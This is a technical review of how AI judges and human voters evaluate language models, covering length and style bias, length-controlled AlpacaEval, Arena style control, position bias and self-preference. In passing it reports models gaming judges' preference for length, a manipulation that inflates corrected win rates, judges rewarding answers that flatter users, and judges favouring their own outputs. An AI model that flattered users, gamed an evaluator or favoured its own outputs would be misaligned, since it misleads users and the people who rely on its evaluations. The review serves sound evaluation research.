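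The top of the ranking can be fragile even with the same voters. Kargi and Salinas cite a 2026 paper on this, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Swapping the top two models hardly affects a correlation over 50 models, but it changes which one a company can call the best.

Companies can also influence which models voters see. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues object that Arena let some large developers test several private variants of a model and publish only the best result. Arena replied that it invites all developers to submit models, and that it isn't unfair to one developer if another chooses to submit more.

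This reply addresses access to the site but not the statistical effect of picking the best result. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 8 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 12 points too high on average, just by luck. New votes after release would remove this advantage if the site ignored the earlier votes. They would not remove a real difference between variants, such as a style that voters like. A judge that didn't favor that style would then seem to have ranked the model too low.

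## How much do length and formatting sway the verdict?

Models usually write longer answers after training on preferences. A judge biased toward long answers will score the training method higher for the extra length, even if the answers are no better. The method that lengthens answers most could then rank first for that reason alone.

### How much longer do answers get?

In the AlpacaFarm experiments, every method started from the same SFT model, whose answers averaged 278 characters. Dubois and colleagues report average lengths for four methods trained on human labels, and all four made the answers longer.

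| Model or method | Average length (characters) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 40 steps | 683 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 458 | 45.7 |
| Binary FeedME | 371 | 37.9 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 278 | 44.3 |

With simulated labels, best-of-16 averaged 571 characters, and PPO averaged 638 after 20 steps and 863 after 80. (The paper's main text gives PPO's 637 as a number of tokens, but the appendix lists it in characters, and the models could not write more than 300 tokens.)

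Ranking the four preference methods by answer length gives the same order as ranking them by human win rate. The simulator also ranked these four correctly, but a judge that only counted characters would have done the same, so the match is weaker evidence than it first seemed that simulated annotators recognise good answers. Length doesn't explain every result, though. People rated binary FeedME below the SFT model, whose answers were shorter. The original LLaMA 7B wrote the longest answers, at 951 characters, but had the lowest win rate with both people and simulated annotators.

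### When is it wrong to prefer the longer answer?

When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named work, money, relationships, health and family in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list and explained each cause. Someone who wanted to understand stress could reasonably prefer the list, but someone who just wanted the five causes might not.

A judge is right to pick a longer answer when the extra text adds useful information. If the extra text adds nothing but both people and the judge favor it, their rankings will still match, although both will overrate methods that lengthen answers. If only the judge favors it, the judge may rank a method first that people would not.

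Dubois and colleagues found that people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated annotators preferred it 64% of the time. For answers with lists, the rates were 69% and 63%. The researchers conclude that their simulated annotators match human style preferences well. But these figures come from ordinary pairs, in which the longer answer may also be more complete, so they don't show whether length itself mattered. Similar rates also don't mean that people and simulated annotators chose the longer answer in the same comparisons. People might choose it mostly when it adds information, and simulated annotators mostly when it adds padding.

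### How much of PPO's gain comes from length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained LLaMA 7B models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human preferences between answers to general questions, Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange with preferences determined by users' upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with artificially generated preferences. PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

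To find out how much PPO improved answers of a given length, they sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide. They then calculated how much the reward model's average score rose within each group b, and averaged these rises according to the number of answers in each group:

non-length gain = Σ (n_b / N) × (PPO score_b − SFT score_b)

Suppose short answers from the SFT model score 0 and long ones score 1, and that PPO raises both scores by 0.1. If PPO also increases the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7 gain, or 14%, comes from higher scores for answers of the same length.

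Singhal and colleagues measured how much of PPO's gain in reward score over the SFT model did not come from longer answers. This share was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, so length accounted for almost the whole gain on WebGPT. The WebGPT and Stack figures are less certain because the SFT and PPO answers overlapped little in length. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model, the shares were 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. These percentages describe the reward model's score, which may not match how much people liked the answers.

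The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators compared each model with the SFT model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with average token counts in brackets.

| Model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
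|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the annotators' verdicts did not separate PPO using a reward model trained on thousands of preferences from PPO using a formula that counts tokens.

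The annotators did not simply reward length. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer answers than the length formula did, yet these did little or no better than ordinary SFT answers. On WebGPT, the length formula added only 18 tokens to the average answer and still reached 56%.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting stopped the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to write more descriptive ones. Without the penalty, the formula produced answers of more than 160 tokens on WebGPT and RLCD, but their win rates were only 53% and 51%. Some of the gain may therefore come from useful detail, which a judge should reward. The main experiments used no new human verdicts, so they can't show how much of the gain people would have recognised.

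The same annotators sometimes preferred much shorter answers. On Stack, the researchers balanced the training pairs so that preferred answers were, on average, no longer than rejected ones. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, and the annotators preferred these to standard PPO's 257-token answers 57% of the time.

Much of the lengthening seems to start in the reward model. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of training pairs on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD, only a modest tilt. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The reward models made low-confidence predictions on most training pairs, and their confident predictions mostly followed length, including the wrong ones.

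In a simulated experiment, the annotators' preference for length can count twice, first by leading the methods to produce longer answers and then by leading the same annotators to favour those answers in the final evaluation.

### What happens when only the style changes?

Researchers can separate style from content by rewriting an answer and checking whether the verdict changes. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues did this in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), using Arena-Hard answers from a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO. GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, wrote three versions of every answer, one repetitive, one as short as possible and one sarcastic, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claims. For another version, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer.

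| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These drops are relative, so a model that scored 50% would fall to 43.5% with wrong facts and to 18.5% with short answers. With this judge, a training method that made answers more concise could lower a model's score far more than one that introduced errors.

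However, the experiment collected no human verdicts on the rewritten answers, so it doesn't show whether people would have judged them differently from GPT-4o-mini. Like GPT-4o-mini, people might dislike heavily compressed answers, especially to technical problems where the explanation matters, and might overlook a single wrong fact. Few would want a sarcastic assistant.

Feuer and colleagues also had four judges rate answers overall and on five criteria. Across the models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. The last figure suggests that the judges gave little credit for brevity, even though their prompt listed conciseness as a criterion. The correlation with style doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge's overall preference for an answer may raise its ratings on several criteria at once.

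In this study, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters ranked above a version of GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues attribute this to its wordy, instructive and blandly polite answers. They also found that replacing Arena-Hard's prompts with questions from non-technical forums hardly changed the ranking. This could mean that the judge mainly rewarded style, or that the better models were better at both kinds of question.

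Human votes may share this weakness to a lesser degree. Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models' Arena-Hard scores and human votes on Arena with their results on HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with answer keys. Arena-Hard's scores correlated with these results at 0.40 and 0.51, while the human votes correlated at 0.68 and 0.65. With only eight models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

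*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) added human verdicts to this kind of test. A language model exaggerated one feature of an answer at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Since rewriting can introduce other changes, the researchers had the model rewrite the exaggerated answer back into the original style and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority verdict with those of four reward models and three general-purpose judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

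The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, so people evidently liked lists too. The general-purpose judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the version that agreed too much with the user about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A method that taught a model to flatter users could therefore score well with these judges without pleasing people more.

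Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. That is only somewhat more often than a single AlpacaFarm crowdworker, who disagreed with the majority of three others about a third of the time. The exaggerated features' correlations with preferences are clearer evidence of bias, averaging −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for a reward model.

Part of this preference may come from the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A reward model could amplify a modest preference in the labels, as in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues.

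It is hard to change the length of an answer without changing its content. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the wordy answer about exercise mentions jogging, sessions of at least 30 minutes and a stress hormone, none of which appear in the short version. Some readers would find these details useful, so choosing the longer version is not always a mistake. Neither rewriting study isolated bold type, emoji or a confident tone, though Bharadwaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference models favoured emoji.

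Even a mild preference for length can decide a comparison between training methods. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If a method's answers are longer than the reference model's in a share p of comparisons, its win rate is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

A method that raises p from 50% to 80% without improving the answers gains six points, more than PPO's lead over best-of-n in either AlpacaFarm experiment.

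### Do newer judges still prefer longer answers?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found almost no preference for length. They recommend that researchers stop prioritizing length bias when checking judges that use a standard pairwise prompt. They warn that they tried only one prompt and don't claim to have shown that the bias is gone.

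Each judge compared 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders. For each judge, Norman and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers. The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and all but three judges were below 0.005. If length counts only as longer or shorter, a correlation of r corresponds to choosing the longer answer with probability (1 + r)/2. A judge with a correlation of 0.01 would then choose the longer answer 50.5% of the time, while AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, who chose it 62% of the time, would have a correlation of 0.24.

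Newer models can't fully explain such low values. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that penalised short answers so heavily in the experiment by Feuer and colleagues, dates from 2024. GPT-4o, one of the judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues, had a correlation of only 0.003 here.

The prompts may account for some of the difference. Feuer and colleagues asked for ratings on five criteria, while Norman and colleagues used a different template and suppressed the models' reasoning where they could. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses prompts of increasing strength to show that a judge can declare more ties when it heavily discounts presentation. No study has run these judges with both sets of instructions on the same answers, so the size of the prompt's effect is unknown.

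The definition of the bias probably matters more. The rewriting experiments change an answer's style and record how the verdict changes. A correlation over ordinary pairs mixes the effect of length with every other difference between the answers. A judge biased toward padding could still have a correlation of zero if the longer MT-Bench answers were often worse. Calculating the same correlation for the human votes would help separate these effects, but Norman and colleagues don't report it.

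The correlations are also surprisingly close to zero. Excluding ties, the judges agreed with the human votes 79% to 85% of the time. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time. If the MT-Bench voters did the same, a judge that agreed with them 83% of the time, with errors unrelated to length, would choose the longer answer in 0.62 × 0.83 + 0.38 × 0.17 = 58% of comparisons, which is a correlation of about 0.16. Even if neither the voters nor the judge had any preference for length, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction with this many pairs.

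One possible explanation is that the analysis combined the two orders incorrectly. Suppose a judge always chooses the longer answer. If the analysis records which position won but doesn't reverse the length difference when the answers swap places, the two verdicts on each pair cancel out and the correlation is zero. The paper doesn't explain how the verdicts were coded, so this is only a guess. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would let others check.

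The rewriting experiments are better evidence about whether judges reward length itself, but the newest judges they used date from early 2025. Repeating them with current judges would not be expensive, since three human votes on each of 100 pairs would cost about $90 at the rates Dubois and colleagues paid.

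## Can length and style be taken out of the score?

Researchers can correct the win rate for length without changing the judge's verdicts. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. Three of the four researchers had worked on AlpacaFarm, where they did not correct for length because people and simulated annotators had similar length preferences. They began correcting for it after AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, because developers could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that would probably not work on people.

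### A regression with three terms

In the version of AlpacaEval they corrected, GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the reference answers and judged the comparisons. For each of the 805 instructions, it gave a probability that the evaluated model's answer was better. Dubois and colleagues predict this probability with a logistic regression:

P(m beats b) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γₓ]

Here m is the evaluated model, b is the reference model and x is the instruction. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), turns any number u into a probability, and it turns zero into 50%.

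The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in strength between the two models, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

In the length term, d is how much longer the evaluated model's answer is than the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ describes how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function approaches 1 as its input grows (tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(3) is 0.995), so extra text matters less and less once an answer is already much longer than the reference.

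The instruction term allows for the reference model being better at some tasks than others. In this term, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the reference model, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much the evaluated model's results depend on that difficulty. The term accounts for some of the variation between instructions, which makes the other estimates more precise.

If both answers are equally long, d is zero and so is the length term. The corrected win rate is the average of what remains over all instructions:

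corrected win rate = average of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γₓ]

This example ignores the instruction term and assumes a model term of −0.4, a φ of 0.8 and answers one standard deviation longer than the reference answers. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the raw win rate is logistic(0.21), or about 55%. Removing the length term gives a corrected win rate of logistic(−0.4), or about 40%. The model seems to beat the reference model but would lose to it at equal length. If its answers were three standard deviations longer, the raw win rate would rise only to 60%, and the corrected rate would still be 40%.

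The correction preserves two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, because every difference is zero. If the two models swap roles, the new win rate is 100% minus the old one, because all three terms change sign (the length term does so because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u)). In the example, the reference model's corrected win rate against the evaluated model is therefore 60%. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by answer length, don't have these properties.

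Dubois and colleagues estimate γₓ from all the models together, then fit the other terms separately for each model. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore does not change the existing scores.

They also regularise φ, which means that the fitting procedure penalises large values of it. Without this penalty, a developer could cheat by cutting most answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference answers and about as long. The regression would attribute the short answers' losses to their length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length only if something is left to explain. This reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three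 times the raw one, and had almost no effect on models whose answers hadn't been manipulated.

### Does the correction improve the ranking?

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the win rates of four of these models.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
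| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Corrected | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

The correction reduced GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10 and Mixtral's from 11 points to less than one. Claude 2.1's range shrank much less, and its corrected win rate still varied by 12 points. With the standard prompt, Claude 2.1 was five points behind the older GPT-4 model, but asking it for more detail closed the gap. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful. Even so, a training method that makes answers longer could overtake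 a close rival after the correction.

Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which recalculates the correlations on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for this improvement. This is encouraging but misses the usual 0.05 threshold. A high correlation over a varied group of models is also little evidence of agreement on closely matched models, where Xu and colleagues found it to be much weaker.

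The correction mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. Dubois and colleagues report that open models trained with RLHF lost the most places. One version of Mistral, trained with DPO and using best-of-16 sampling, averaged 2,616 characters per answer. Its raw win rate was 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. The correction lowered its win rate to 30.0% and raised that of Claude 3 Opus to 40.4%. They suggest that open models had exploited the judge's preference for length. Developers may not have done this on purpose, because preference training often lengthens answers.

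Dubois and colleagues also tried two corrections others had proposed. The length-balanced win rate averages a model's results on answers longer than the reference with its results on shorter ones. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. The table compares them by the normalised standard deviation of the score across the three prompts, which measures how much asking for short or long answers changes the score.

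| Score | Correlation with Arena | Variation across prompts | Points gained by cutting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced win rate is easy to manipulate because a model with only a few long answers can gain a lot from them. The choice between the other two is less clear. The regression had the higher correlation with Arena, but its lead was smaller than its improvement over the raw score, and even that improvement was uncertain.

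### How does Arena control for style?

Human votes can also reflect length and formatting. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a similar correction for Arena's ranking, which they call style control. They add four style terms to the Bradley–Terry regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic[(θ_A − θ_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄]

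The z values describe how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ describes how much that difference affects votes. Arena then ranks the models by θ alone. For length, the researchers divide the difference by the sum:

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token difference gives a z₁ of 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens.

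Li and colleagues found that length mattered most and formatting had a secondary effect. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Arena fits one set of style coefficients for all models, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each. With shared coefficients, the effect of length can be estimated from votes on other models even if one model always writes long answers. But this assumes that length has the same effect for every model, which may be false if one model's longer answers add explanation and another's add repetition.

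Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has used the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default since August 2025, because style affected votes differently in search. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emoji and the emotional tone of answers. The code is public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so researchers can apply the same kind of correction to their own comparisons.

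A judge that favors long answers may match Arena's ordinary human ranking better than its style-controlled one. A reported correlation with Arena is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which ranking they used.

### Can researchers avoid the problem instead?

Researchers can also compare answers that are already similar in length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval with five reference answers per instruction. GPT-4 wrote one answer of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400 words, and so on up to 1,000 words. The judge compares each test answer with the reference answer in the same length range.

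Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to test how much of DPO's benefit came from longer answers. They compared three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after DPO, which lengthened the average answer from about 200 words to about 275.

| Model size | Gain from DPO on AlpacaEval (points) | Gain from DPO on AdapAlpaca (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13 billion parameters | 6.5 | 5.1 |
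| 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 7.0 |

DPO still helped when lengths were matched, but between 16% and 32% of its gain disappeared. This probably understates the effect of length, because all the models had higher win rates on AdapAlpaca, and when win rates are low, the same improvement adds more percentage points to a higher starting rate. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for this, a third to almost half of the gain disappeared.

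Matching lengths is easier to understand than a regression, but a 40-word answer and a 190-word answer count as matched because they fall in the same range. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the length of a reference answer may change its quality. If a question needs only one sentence, an 800-word reference answer will be full of padding and easy to beat.

Another option is to tell the evaluated model how long its answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the right length is unclear for many requests, so a benchmark should state a limit. The paper also shows that length-controlled AlpacaEval can still be manipulated. Asking a DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B for answers of different lengths made its length-controlled win rate vary between 23% and 29%. Stating a limit would make it harder to win by writing more, but it would also test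 whether models follow limits, which is a separate skill, and a method could rise in the ranking because it improved that skill.

Telling the judge to ignore length is simpler but less dependable. Listing conciseness in the prompt had little effect on the judges that Feuer and colleagues tested, and stronger instructions can produce more ties.

Some researchers try to remove the preference for length from the reward model before it affects training. As Dubois and colleagues explain, *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (Shen et al., 2023) and *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2024) train a reward model to predict both length and reward so that it can separate the two. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) adapts the idea to DPO. These methods can discourage padding during training, but they can't correct a commercial judge that researchers can't retrain. The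 final score still needs correcting, because a judge may still prefer whichever method produces the longest answers.

### What if a longer answer is better because it says more?

Length-controlled AlpacaEval removes any advantage that goes along with length, whether or not the judge was right to reward it. Suppose one judge prefers long answers for their own sake, while another ignores length but rewards useful detail, which long answers usually contain more of. Both could give the same verdicts on the same answers, so the regression used to control for length would lower the model's win rate equally, say from 55% to 40%. This would correct the first judge's bias, but with the second judge it would penalise the model for giving better answers. More verdicts on the same answers would not distinguish the two cases, because the regression accounts for the answers' length but not for how much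 useful detail they contain.

Li and colleagues recognise the same problem in Arena's style control. A step-by-step explanation, for example, can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They describe their analysis as observational and hope to run randomised trials in which they vary length or formatting themselves.

Dubois and colleagues accept that comparing answers as if they were equally long is a simplifying assumption. They argue that length may be a reasonable sign of quality at first, but becomes less reliable as developers optimise their models for the benchmark score. They also want a benchmark to measure content more than style, and to depend more on the model than on how someone prompts it. The higher correlation with Arena gives them some support, because agreement with Arena voters would probably have fallen if the correction had mainly removed quality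 that those voters valued.

Hu and colleagues think a judge prefers longer answers mainly because they contain more information, not because they are long. When they repeated an answer three times, the repeated version lost to the original more than half the time. The judge therefore did not reward every kind of length, although the repetition was also an obvious fault.

They also had people judge GPT-4's answers to three different prompts. The last prompt in the table asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

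| Prompt | Human win rate, ordinary reference (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Human win rate, length-matched reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues compare length-controlled win rates with human win rates against the ordinary reference, and conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. This is not a fair test of the correction, because those human verdicts include people's own reaction to length, which the correction is meant to remove. Human verdicts on length-matched answers are a better test, and the length-controlled win rates are closer to them for all three prompts.

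In the last row, people preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 59% of the time even when the reference answers were similar in length. The length-controlled win rate was 49%, which suggests that the detailed answers were no better than GPT-4's ordinary ones. The correction seems to have removed credit for some real quality, although this is only one prompt for one model.

Reporting both the raw and the corrected win rate helps when it's unclear how much of the advantage of longer responses is deserved. In the earlier example, the fair win rate would be 55% if all of that advantage were deserved, about 48% if half were, and 40% if none were. The evidence that a training method is best is stronger if it ranks first on both scores than if it ranks first on only one.

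This reasoning fails if the correction is badly estimated. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out in an appendix that the regression needs some long and some short answers from every model. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, and AlpacaEval does not check it. If a model always writes longer answers than the reference model, the data don't show how it would do at equal length.

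For example, suppose every answer is at least two standard deviations longer than the reference answer, so that tanh is always between 0.96 and 1. A model term of −0.4 with a length coefficient of 0.6 and a model term of 0.2 with a length coefficient of zero would both predict a raw win rate of about 55%, but the corrected win rates would be 40% and 55% respectively. Because the fitting procedure penalises large length coefficients, it would tend to produce the second pair of values and could overrate the model.

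The appendix describes a possible case of this. After supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers were 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate then looked too high compared with its results on MixEval-Hard, a test with known correct answers. The two benchmarks measure different things, and the researchers did not confirm the cause. They suggest prompting such a model for shorter answers, so that the regression can be fitted to some short answers too.

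## Do judges favour a position, themselves or related models?

Besides length and style, a judge's verdict can depend on where an answer appears in the prompt and which model wrote it. A judge with position bias favours the first or second answer regardless of content. A judge with self-preference favours its own answers more than their quality warrants, and one with family preference does the same for answers from related models. Swapping the order of the answers easily exposes position bias. The other two biases are harder to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answer because it is better.

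### What does swapping the answers reveal?

Norman and colleagues show each judge every pair of answers in both orders and measure position bias and flip rate. Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is reversed.

Suppose a judge always names a winner. In a share f₁ of pairs it picks whichever answer comes first, and in a share f₂ it picks whichever comes second. Then

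flip rate = f₁ + f₂

position bias = |f₁ − f₂| / 2.

If f₁ and f₂ are both 20%, position bias is zero, yet the verdict depends on the order in 40% of pairs. A judge can therefore be unreliable even with a low position bias, although a high bias does show that it is unreliable. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest position bias (0.002) and Qwen 3 8B the highest (0.192). If Qwen always named a winner, its verdict must have changed with the order in at least 38% of pairs. Newer and larger models generally had less position bias, but GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083.

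Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order won't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would have a perfect test–retest reliability of 1. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges with the strongest position bias, almost always repeated their verdicts, and both had a reliability above 0.95. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so high reliability was to be expected.

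Han and Kim found a similar contrast in a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They ran it three times on about 500 comparisons, using both response orders each time, and its combined verdict on each comparison was the same in all three runs. But in 14% of all their comparisons, its verdicts in the two orders did not match.

Some flips come from random variation rather than position. If a judge picks answer X with probability p in either order, and the two verdicts are independent, it flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a flip rate of 55.4% across judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Random variation of this kind can't explain a rate above 50%, so position must have influenced many verdicts.

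More accurate judges tend to flip less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is objectively better, and found a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters flipped 32% of the time, while MiniMax's judges flipped between 12% and 15% of the time.

### What happens to the conflicting verdicts?

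Suppose a judge compares a new method's answers with a reference model's on 100 instructions, with each pair shown in both orders. It prefers the new method both times on 45 instructions and the reference both times on 25. On the other 30, it picks whichever answer comes first.

| Procedure | New method's win rate |
|---|---|
| Always show the new method first | 75% |
| Always show the new method second | 45% |
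| Use both orders and average | 60% |
| Use both orders and count conflicts as ties | 60% |
| Use both orders and drop conflicts | 64% |

If every comparison uses the same order, the researcher's choice of order determines whether the new method beats the reference. Randomising the order for each instruction gives 60% on average, but with more sampling error than using both orders.

Averaging the scores from the two orders gives the same result here as counting conflicts as ties, because a win and a loss average to 0.5. But if the verdict is a tie in one order and a win in the other, averaging gives the winner 0.75, while Han and Kim's rule gives it 0.5.

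Both procedures pull win rates towards 50%. If c is the share of conflicts and w is the win rate on the remaining comparisons, the score is 0.5c + (1 − c)w. A method with w = 64% and 30% conflicts scores 59.8%, while one with w = 62% and 10% conflicts scores 60.8%. Dropping the conflicts would reverse their order. Keeping them is usually better, since a conflict often means that the judge's preference between the answers is weak, which is also information about the method.

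### Does a judge prefer its own answer because it is better?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-preference as a judge scoring its own answers higher than others that human annotators consider equally good. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could, to some extent, distinguish their own texts from those of people and other models. When they fine-tuned models to change this ability, self-preference increased linearly with self-recognition. After further controlled experiments, they argue that recognition helps cause the preference.

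A judge can also favour its own answer without recognising it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* points out that judging an answer often involves answering the question again. Two copies of the same model are likely to reach the same answer, even when it is wrong, so the judge will tend to approve of it.

Much of the early work used subjective tasks, where it's hard to say whether the judge was right to prefer its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions with checkable answers. They found that most self-preference in strong models was justified. On the mathematics problems, about 95% of Llama 3 70B's self-preference was justified, because its own answer was the correct one. But when strong models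 were wrong, they preferred their own wrong answers more often than weaker models did. Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, similarly reports that stronger models judged better overall but lost more accuracy on questions they had answered wrongly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express the distinction as a formula. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, h the rate at which it chooses its own answer when that answer is worse, and l the rate when it is better. The judge's excess preference for itself is

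bias = (1 − a)h − a(1 − l).

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses its own answer even though that answer isn't better. The second is the share in which it rejects its own answer even though that answer is better. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge chooses it in 95% of those and 40% of the rest. The judge then chooses its own answer in 73% of all comparisons, 13 points too often. This is the first term (16 points) minus the second (3 points).

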